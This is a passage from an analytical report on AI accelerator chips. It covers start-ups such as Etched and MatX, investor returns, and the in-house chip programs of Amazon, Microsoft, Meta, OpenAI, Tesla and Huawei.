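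The main innovation Etched describes is low voltage. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to a quarter. Etched's arithmetic circuits run at under half the usual voltage, which in principle lets it fit several times as many into the same power budget. But circuits switch more slowly at low voltage, and small manufacturing differences disrupt them more easily. Etched hasn't explained how it deals with these problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). The same article repeats a claim that Etched's links between chips take 700 milliseconds to do what takes rivals 4,000. The ratio may be right, but the unit must be nanoseconds, because a chatbot whose chips took four seconds to exchange a message would be too slow to use.

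Its valuation rose much faster than its deliveries:

- In December 2025, investors valued Etched at $5 billion.
- By June 30, 2026, it had raised $800 million and signed $1 billion in sales contracts, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*, reported.
- On July 23, a $300 million round led by the venture firm Sequoia valued it at $10.3 billion.
- In the same month it shipped its first rack, to the trading firm Jane Street.
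- On August 18, Jane Street led a $700 million round at $21 billion, Etched (2026) announced.

Etched's valuation doubled in 26 days, according to The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*, and the only customer known to have received a machine was also the lead investor. Jane Street said it had tested the chip and was pleased with the early results. A firm with its quantitative skill wouldn't lightly put a bad chip into its own data center, but it also gains when Etched's valuation rises.

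The $1 billion in contracts is more informative, though it isn't revenue. At $25,000 each, the cost of a finished Ironwood, that would buy about 40,000 chips, enough for a good design to recover its cost. Two of Etched's investors may also help it get parts. VentureTech Alliance has ties to TSMC, and SK Hynix makes HBM. Both are harder for a small company to win over than a venture fund.

The other companies have taken quite different approaches.

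**MatX.** Reiner Pope and Mike Gunter, who both worked on TPUs at Google, founded MatX to build chips for large language models. Their design keeps weights in fast on-chip memory and uses HBM to store the record of a long conversation. MatX raised $500 million in early 2026 in a round that Jane Street co-led. The company is the most direct test of how much of Google's skill leaves with its engineers, but it has no product to judge yet.

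**d-Matrix**, a California company, sells an accelerator card called Corsair that works beside GPUs rather than replacing them. In June 2026 it announced full production, and it says cloud companies and AI laboratories have placed orders. In April it bought the data-center business of GigaIO, which has expertise in connecting whole racks (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*). Customers can add Corsair for the parts of a job where speed matters and keep their existing software for the rest, so d-Matrix requires a smaller commitment than Graphcore did.

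At Taalas, Ljubisa Bajic, who had earlier co-founded Tenstorrent, pursued an extreme form of specialization by wiring a model's weights into the chip itself, so the chip does not have to load them. Taalas said its first product ran a small open model with 8 billion weights at about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Each new model requires a new chip, although Taalas says it needs to change only two layers of the design, which takes about two months. AMD has since bought the company. Unlike Taalas on its own, AMD can offer such chips to customers whose models rarely change and GPUs to everyone else.

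Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer who had worked at AMD, Apple and Tesla, runs **Tenstorrent**. The company uses the memory found in graphics cards, which is cheaper than HBM, and publishes its software, whereas Google keeps its compiler private. Investors valued it at about $2.6 billion in 2024. Reports of sale talks in 2026 suggest that low cost and openness haven't been enough to attract large customers, though the company may just have received a good offer.

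Outside the United States, the London company Fractile raised $220 million in May and, according to Haranas, has reportedly discussed selling chips to Anthropic when they are ready in 2027. The South Korean company FuriosaAI turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025 and planned to make 20,000 of its accelerator cards this year.

### Claims and tests

Orders and valuations reflect what buyers and investors expect. Someone other than its maker has to test a chip to show how good it is, and nobody has published such a test for most of these companies. Martin's list of the year's leading chips shows what people use instead of such tests.

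| Chip | Claimed advantage | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-4 (three wafer-size chips) | up to 30 times as many tokens a second per user | GPUs |
| d-Matrix Corsair | up to 10 times faster interactive inference when combined with Nvidia's GPUs | the GPUs on their own, apparently |
| Axelera Europa | up to 6 times as many tokens a second | an unnamed leading competitor |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 3.5 times the throughput per rack | Nvidia's H100 |
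| AMD MI350P | 18% faster on a video model | Nvidia's B300 |

AMD, an established GPU maker, took its figure from MLPerf, and it is by far the smallest. The other figures may be accurate for the cases their makers chose. But "up to" lets a company report its best result, and FuriosaAI compares its rack with the H100, a 2022 GPU that Nvidia has since replaced twice. Comparing speed per user also favors chips with on-chip memory. A GPU can answer a single user faster with smaller batches and a higher cost per token, so a fair comparison has to hold either speed or cost fixed.

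New chip makers should want outside tests like SemiAnalysis's tests of Ironwood. A start-up may fear results as mixed as those, but they gave Google evidence that buyers could use, including evidence of where not to use a TPU. Cerebras, which stayed out of MLPerf for years, gained more credibility from Artificial Analysis's speed tests than from its own claims about how many times faster its chips were.

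### Who gained, and how often

The people who paid for the first wave did better, taken together, than its products. A rough account needs an assumption about the total invested. Suppose that the $3 billion a year lasted for eight years after the first $1.5 billion, which makes about $25 billion. On the other side:

| Company | Value to owners |
|---|---|
| Cerebras, at its last private valuation (February 2026) | $23 billion |
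| Groq | $17 billion |
| Habana | $2 billion |
| Graphcore | $0.6 billion |
| Nervana | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $43 billion |

That is about 1.7 times the money invested. The figure doesn't account for the remaining value of private companies, or for the share that went to founders and employees instead of investors. The returns were also uneven. The owners of all the start-ups on the list except Cerebras and Groq got $3 billion in total. An investor with shares in every start-up would have done fairly well, but most investors with shares in just one or two would have lost money.

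Intel, SoftBank, Nvidia and AMD bought or absorbed five of the ten companies in the first table. That is some comfort to a founder who hopes to sell, but not to customers, because a new owner may drop a product, as Intel did with Nervana's. Buyers who know this history will ask a start-up what happens to their software if the company is sold, and they will put less work into porting it as a result.

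The table lists the companies that people remember, which makes the odds of success look better than they were. Wave Computing, which raised more than $200 million, filed for bankruptcy in 2020 and seldom appears in accounts of the field, and many of the 45 start-ups of 2016 and 2017 are even less well documented. The results also depend on the date of the count. Someone counting in 2023 would probably have put Groq among the failures. Mythic ran out of money in late 2022 but had new investors a few months later.

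A proper base rate would start from a complete list made at the time, such as the 45, and follow every company on it to a fixed date. It would also settle in advance what counts as success, because the answer changes with the standard:

1. The company made a working chip.
2. It sold at least 30,000 chips, or the equivalent in computing time, which is roughly where a good design starts to pay.
3. Its owners got back more than they had invested.
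4. It was still independent and selling its own new designs after ten years.

Nobody seems to have published such a count. By the fourth standard, Cerebras is the clearest success. If it was the only one among 45 similar companies, the observed rate is about 2%, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 12%. Even that range assumes independent outcomes, and these weren't independent, because all the companies competed with Nvidia, depended on the same foundry and faced the same sudden turn to large language models.

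The first wave's odds may not apply to the second. Etched alone has raised $1.9 billion, more than those 45 companies raised together in 18 months. It can also sell to AI laboratories that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing and want more suppliers, and no such buyers existed in 2017. But the start-ups of 2017 had the advantage that customers who wanted an alternative to Nvidia couldn't buy a TPU.

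## Large companies that build their own chips

A company that already spends billions of dollars a year on computing can be the first user of its own chips, as Google was in 2015, while a start-up has to find a customer willing to try its chips first. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Tesla have all designed accelerators for their own work since then, with very different results.

| Company | First AI chip in service | Generations so far | Main use | Outside users | Position in December 2026 |
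|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2019 | Two of Inferentia, three of Trainium | Training and inference | Anthropic, OpenAI and many smaller companies | Trainium4 due in late 2027 |
| Microsoft | 2024 | Two of Maia | Inference | None named | Maia 300 due in 2027 |
| Meta | 2024 | Three of MTIA | Ranking posts and advertisements | None | More versions due by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | Due by the end of 2026 | One | Inference | Oracle plans to offer it | Tested, about to enter service |
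| Tesla | 2023 | One | Training on driving video | None | Wound down in 2025, restart announced in 2026 |

### Amazon's acquired design team

Amazon's program is the closest parallel to Google's. In January 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, reportedly for about $350 million. Annapurna's engineers first built Nitro, a card that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's CPU, and then Graviton, a CPU that Amazon introduced in 2018. Amazon wanted Nitro cards in nearly every new server in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), so the engineers already had a guaranteed buyer when they began work on AI accelerators.

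Amazon bought Annapurna for well below VBsemi's $581 million estimate for designing a single 3-nanometer chip. Intel's purchase of Nervana the following year cost about as much as Amazon's, and Intel got almost nothing from it. Both purchases brought in capable engineers, but Nervana's team had to make a chip that outside customers would choose over Nvidia's, while Annapurna's team had several years in which its work only had to satisfy Amazon.

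| Chip | Available to AWS customers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | December 2019 | Inference |
| Trainium | October 2022 | Training |
| Inferentia2 | April 2023 | Inference |
| Trainium2 | December 2024 | Both |
| Trainium3 | December 2025 | Both |
| Trainium3SR | Announced December 2026 | Fast inference |
| Trainium4 | Due in the second half of 2027 | Both |

Like Google, Amazon began with an inference chip and used it for its own services. In 2020 it moved most of the speech generation for Alexa, its voice assistant, to Inferentia, and said that this cut the cost by 30%. Amazon had more trouble attracting outside customers, as Google had with its early TPU rentals. According to an internal document that Business Insider described in 2024, AWS customers' use of Inferentia in 2022 was 2.7% of their use of Nvidia's GPUs, and their use of Trainium was 0.5%. Trainium was generally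 available for less than three months of that year, but Inferentia was available throughout.

### Anthropic as Amazon's expert user

Google's own teams provided captive demand for its TPUs. Amazon secured similar demand for its chips by investing in Anthropic, which agreed to train and run its models on them. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and in November 2024 it added another $4 billion. Anthropic's engineers also wrote kernels for Trainium and advised Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit, on later generations.

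Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic, opened in late 2025 with about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to VectorShift's summary of Amazon's results. Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* reports that Anthropic agreed to use a million by the end of that year. In its next results, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had arrived and that customers had claimed all of them. If Anthropic was using a million, it had about 70% of them.

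Trainium2 has a peak speed of 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations a second. By Epoch AI's measure, 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 900,000 Nvidia H100s, a little under a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs.

OpenAI has since become the other big customer. Amazon reported that OpenAI committed early in 2026 to using about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. In its July results, Amazon also listed commitments from Uber, Pinterest and several start-ups, but did not disclose their size.

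Amazon reports the annual revenue rate of its chip business, but the totals don't all cover the same products:

- Last quarter of 2025: more than $10 billion, from Trainium and Graviton
- First quarter of 2026: more than $20 billion, from Trainium, Graviton and Nitro
- Second quarter of 2026: more than $25 billion

Some of the doubling early in 2026 therefore comes from adding Nitro, and none of the totals gives Trainium's revenue separately. The return on Amazon's investment in Anthropic is easier to see. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly on its Anthropic stake. These gains were more than twice what the chip business brings in over a year.

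### Trainium outside AWS

Amazon also plans to follow Google in selling its chips for use outside its own cloud. In July 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centers that Amazon doesn't run (Chen 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). By October Amazon planned to start at the end of 2027, and Jassy said customers kept asking for it (鲍 2026, *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*). Chen (2026, *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*) links the decision to TSMC's manufacturing capacity, which limits how many chips Amazon can sell to anyone.

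Trainium4 should be in production by then. Amazon says it will have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth, and twice the memory capacity, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). A year earlier the targets were six times the performance and four times the bandwidth. AI agents did some of the design work, running hundreds of power experiments in parallel. They finished in under a week what used to take months and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient.

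Amazon has kept arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth in proportion. Trainium3 needs a batch of about 257 tokens to keep its multipliers busy with 8-bit numbers. Trainium4 will need a batch of about the same size if its tenfold figure refers to 4-bit numbers, as last year's sixfold target did. Trainium4's largest tightly linked group will have 1,152 chips, compared with 9,600 in a TPU 8t pod, so Amazon's customers will rely more on the slower network between groups.

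Amazon is also entering the market where Groq and Cerebras found customers. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a version of Amazon's Trainium3 chip built to generate answers quickly. Amazon designed it alongside Ergo, an open-weight model that can produce 2,200 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis once called Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", after the retailer's line of plain, cheap goods, but now sees impressive momentum in Amazon's chip program (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*).

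### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft reportedly began work on an AI chip in 2019. It announced the first Maia in November 2023 and said it would start installing the chip early in 2024, initially for its Copilot assistant and the service through which it sells OpenAI's models (Microsoft). The second, Maia 200, followed in January 2026. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes it as Microsoft's first system built specifically for inference.

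Maia 200 came late because early tests missed Microsoft's goals, The Information reported in August. By then Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of the chips and was using them in a few data centers. They ran Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026), it was unclear at launch when customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, could rent Maia 200. In October Microsoft still named no outside customer for its chips. By the earlier estimates, a company must make about 29,000 units of even a good chip to recover a $1 billion design cost, so Maia 200 may not have paid for itself.

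Microsoft plans to make far more of the next chip. Borkar and Dighe (2026), in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, presented it on October 12, and production begins in 2027. Estimates of the volume differ:

- In August, The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026) put the order under discussion at more than 300,000 chips.
- Microsoft's general manager for Maia replied that the reported figures "don't reflect the scale of our program" (GDN Online).
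- In October, Microsoft spoke of potentially more than a million in 2027, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026).

Microsoft has the money for a million chips, but it may not be able to get the parts. At the rough 15 packages per wafer assumed for TPUs, a million chips would take about 67,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers, nearly half of what MediaTek may get for Google's program that year. They would also need about 1.7 gigawatts of power, since a rack of 96 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts.

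Each Maia 300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory and loads data from it at 18,000 gigabytes a second, 2.5 times as fast as Maia 200. Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, reports that arithmetic speed rises by no more than 36%. The batch size needed to keep the multipliers busy therefore falls by almost half, which suits a service whose users want quick answers. Microsoft claims that a rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. The new rack holds twice as many chips, so the claimed output per chip is up to about 3.5 times as high.

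Microsoft also expects its chip to deliver 40% more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners doubt the figure. Even if the figure is right, Microsoft is comparing a chip that ships in 2027 with GPUs that Nvidia may have replaced by then.

### Meta's MTIA

Meta may have the steadiest internal demand for AI chips of these companies, because it uses its own recommendation models to choose posts, videos and advertisements for billions of people every day. Even so, it canceled an early inference chip after a small trial went badly, and in 2022 it ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead.

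Meta tried again with the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, or MTIA. It announced the first version in May 2023 and put the second to work on recommendations in 2024. The second chip draws only 90 watts. It uses low-power memory instead of HBM, so Meta avoided the most expensive and scarcest part of an accelerator. In March 2025 Meta began a small trial of a training chip. A year later it announced four more versions. The first was already in production for recommendation work, and the others were due by the end of 2027.

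Meta's own chips have succeeded on the work the company knew best, recommendations, for which it says it has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. For its large language models, Meta has depended on GPUs, and it now also runs TPUs in its own data centers. It found buying a competitor's accelerator worthwhile even though it has large internal demand and has developed several generations of its own chips.

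### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would design accelerators and Broadcom would help develop and install them. Installation was to start in the second half of 2026 and reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only and is due in service by the end of 2026, so no installation can have run for long.

In early 2025, Richard Ho, who had worked on TPUs at Google, led OpenAI's chip team, which reportedly had about 40 people. OpenAI gained experience both by hiring him and by paying a company that had helped make every TPU since 2015.

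OpenAI develops the models its chip will run, so its engineers could design Jalapeño for the next models they planned and can adjust those models to fit the chip. Microsoft, by contrast, adapts Maia to OpenAI's design choices when it runs GPT models on the chip. Anthropic, which also develops its own models, is now building a chip team, according to The Next Web.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla trains its driving software on video from its customers' cars. In 2020 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Dojo, the supercomputer Tesla was designing for this work, would become available to others as a web service once Tesla had worked out the bugs. In 2021 Tesla showed Dojo's chip, the D1, which could do 362 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 275 trillion for Google's TPU v4, introduced the same year.

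Tesla put 25 D1 chips on each tile and gave each chip about 440 megabytes of fast on-chip memory but no HBM. Larger amounts of memory were on separate cards at the edge of the tiles. At two bytes each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would fill the on-chip memory of about 3,000 D1 chips, the number in the largest Dojo system Tesla described. Graphcore had also relied on on-chip memory, and both companies were unprepared for models to grow faster than that memory did.

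In September 2023 Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Dojo could add as much as $500 billion to Tesla's market value. In August 2025 Tesla broke up the Dojo team. Musk called the design an "evolutionary dead end" and shifted the engineers' effort to Tesla's chips for cars and robots.

One explanation is that Tesla's demand was too narrow. By late 2024 it was running about 50,000 Nvidia H100s at one site in Texas. On the earlier estimates, that is enough demand to repay the cost of a good design but not a mediocre one. The unusual design made a mediocre result more likely, because nobody outside Tesla had reason to write software for it. Tesla also had a better use for the engineers, since a chip that goes into every new car sells in the millions, which spreads the design cost much further. In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla would resume work on Dojo, now that its next car chip was nearly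 finished.

### Huawei behind export controls

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, released its Ascend 910 training chip in 2019, and by 2021 it had trained a language model with 200 billion parameters on 2,048 of them. American rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so it turned to a Chinese foundry with older processes. From October 2022, American rules also kept Nvidia's best GPUs out of China, which gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix machine, with 384 chips, had about 1.7 times the peak speed of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but used about four times the power. Few buyers who could choose freely would accept that much power use. Huawei's record shows how well an inferior chip can sell when buyers can't get a better one, so it is weak evidence of a new chipmaker's chances in other markets.

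### Years to each milestone

The table gives the year each company's chips first reached each of four milestones. A "leading model" here means a large model that the company presented as competitive with the best of its time.

| Company | First chip in service | Trained a leading model | Outsiders could rent it | Systems for other companies' data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2026 |
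| Amazon | 2019 | 2024 | 2019 | Planned for the end of 2027 |
| Microsoft | 2024 | None announced | Not yet | None announced |
| Meta | 2024 | None announced | Not offered | Not offered |
| OpenAI | Planned for 2026 | None announced | Planned through Oracle | Planned through Oracle |
| Tesla | 2023 | None | Proposed, never offered | Not offered |

Google took two years from its first chip to train a leading model, AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go. Amazon took five years, from Inferentia to its Nova language models of December 2024, and trained those partly on Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon rented out its chips sooner than Google did, starting on the first day, because renting out computers was already its business. If Amazon keeps to its plan, it will sell systems eight years after its first chip, compared with 11 years for Google.

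Amazon took longer than Google to build a training chip. It could read how Google had done it, but the task had become harder by then. AlphaZero used 64 second-generation TPUs for training and 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate practice games. By the time Trainium was ready, a leading language model needed thousands of linked chips that could run for weeks and recover from failures. Google had gradually learned to build such systems as its models grew. A company that starts now has to build one with its first training chip, which helps explain why Microsoft and OpenAI began with inference alone.

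The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft and Meta, because their first chips have been in service for less than three years. Google sold no TPU systems in its first ten years of using TPUs.

### What captive demand provides

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had more computing work than Google had in 2013, but this in-house demand did not guarantee any of them a good first chip. Meta canceled one chip, Microsoft's second was late, and AWS customers hardly used Amazon's first Trainium.

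Captive demand gave these companies time. Amazon could keep improving Trainium for two years with few outside users because its main business was growing anyway, and customers then claimed all of its second-generation training chips. Nervana and Graphcore had no such support. But a large company can also stop more easily than a start-up because it can go back to buying GPUs, as Meta did in 2022 and Tesla in 2025. A program's survival therefore depends on whether managers will pay for a second and third attempt, which is hard to predict from how much the company spends on computing.

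Control over the models a chip will run also matters. Google controlled the models, the framework and the compiler, so it could change any of them to suit the chip. Meta has the same control over the recommendation models that its MTIA chips run. Amazon had few important models of its own in 2019 and gained this kind of control only through Anthropic, in which it invested $8 billion. An entrant without a research laboratory as large as Google's could do the same if it could afford a similar investment.

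### What hired designers save

An entrant can hire a partner for the later engineering, the packaging and the dealings with the foundry. OpenAI's team of about 40 could not have done all that. The partner is paid in margin on every chip, so hiring one makes most sense at low volume. Suppose the partner takes $2,000 per chip, and doing the same work in-house would cost $400 million for each generation:

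$400 million ÷ $2,000 = 200,000 chips

Below that number the partner is cheaper, and above it the company should do the work itself or make two partners compete, as Google now does. Buying a whole team, as Amazon did, costs more at the start but avoids much of the partner's margin later.

Even with a partner, the company that orders a chip must still decide what it should do and make sure software uses it well. Microsoft's missed goals and Meta's canceled chip came from problems in these two areas. The partner also does not write kernels for next year's models.

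### Why they still buy Nvidia's chips

Even companies with working accelerators of their own keep placing large orders with Nvidia. When Microsoft announced the first Maia, the analyst Ben Bajarin said it was "not something that's displacing Nvidia" (ThePrint). After Maia 200 came out, Microsoft repeated that it would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD (Inside Telecom, *Microsoft Launches Maia 200 Chips to Cut Costs*).

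Cloud companies that build their own chips still buy Nvidia's, partly because they sell what customers ask for, and most customers' programs run on CUDA. The head of AWS said in December 2026 that it had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more in two years (Haranas 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Computing is also in short supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that $220 billion of capital spending would still not meet demand in 2026, and that 2027 would probably be the same (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). When customers take everything a company can install, its own chips add to its GPUs instead of replacing them. Nvidia's chips also come with memory and packaging that Nvidia has already secured.

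Amazon's figures allow a rough estimate of the mix. It installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, Jassy said in October, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. That comes to about 2.25 million a year. If a million of these are Nvidia GPUs and the rest are Trainium, Amazon's own chips make up more than half of the total. But a Blackwell GPU has about twice the peak 8-bit speed of a Trainium3:

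- Nvidia: 1 million × 5,000 trillion operations a second
- Trainium3: 1.25 million × 2,520 trillion operations a second

On those figures, Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the computing capacity that Amazon adds each year, whereas Google gets about three-quarters of its capacity from its own TPUs. Trainium4 could quickly reduce Nvidia's share at Amazon if it delivers its tenfold gain, although Nvidia's newer GPUs will also be faster than Blackwell.
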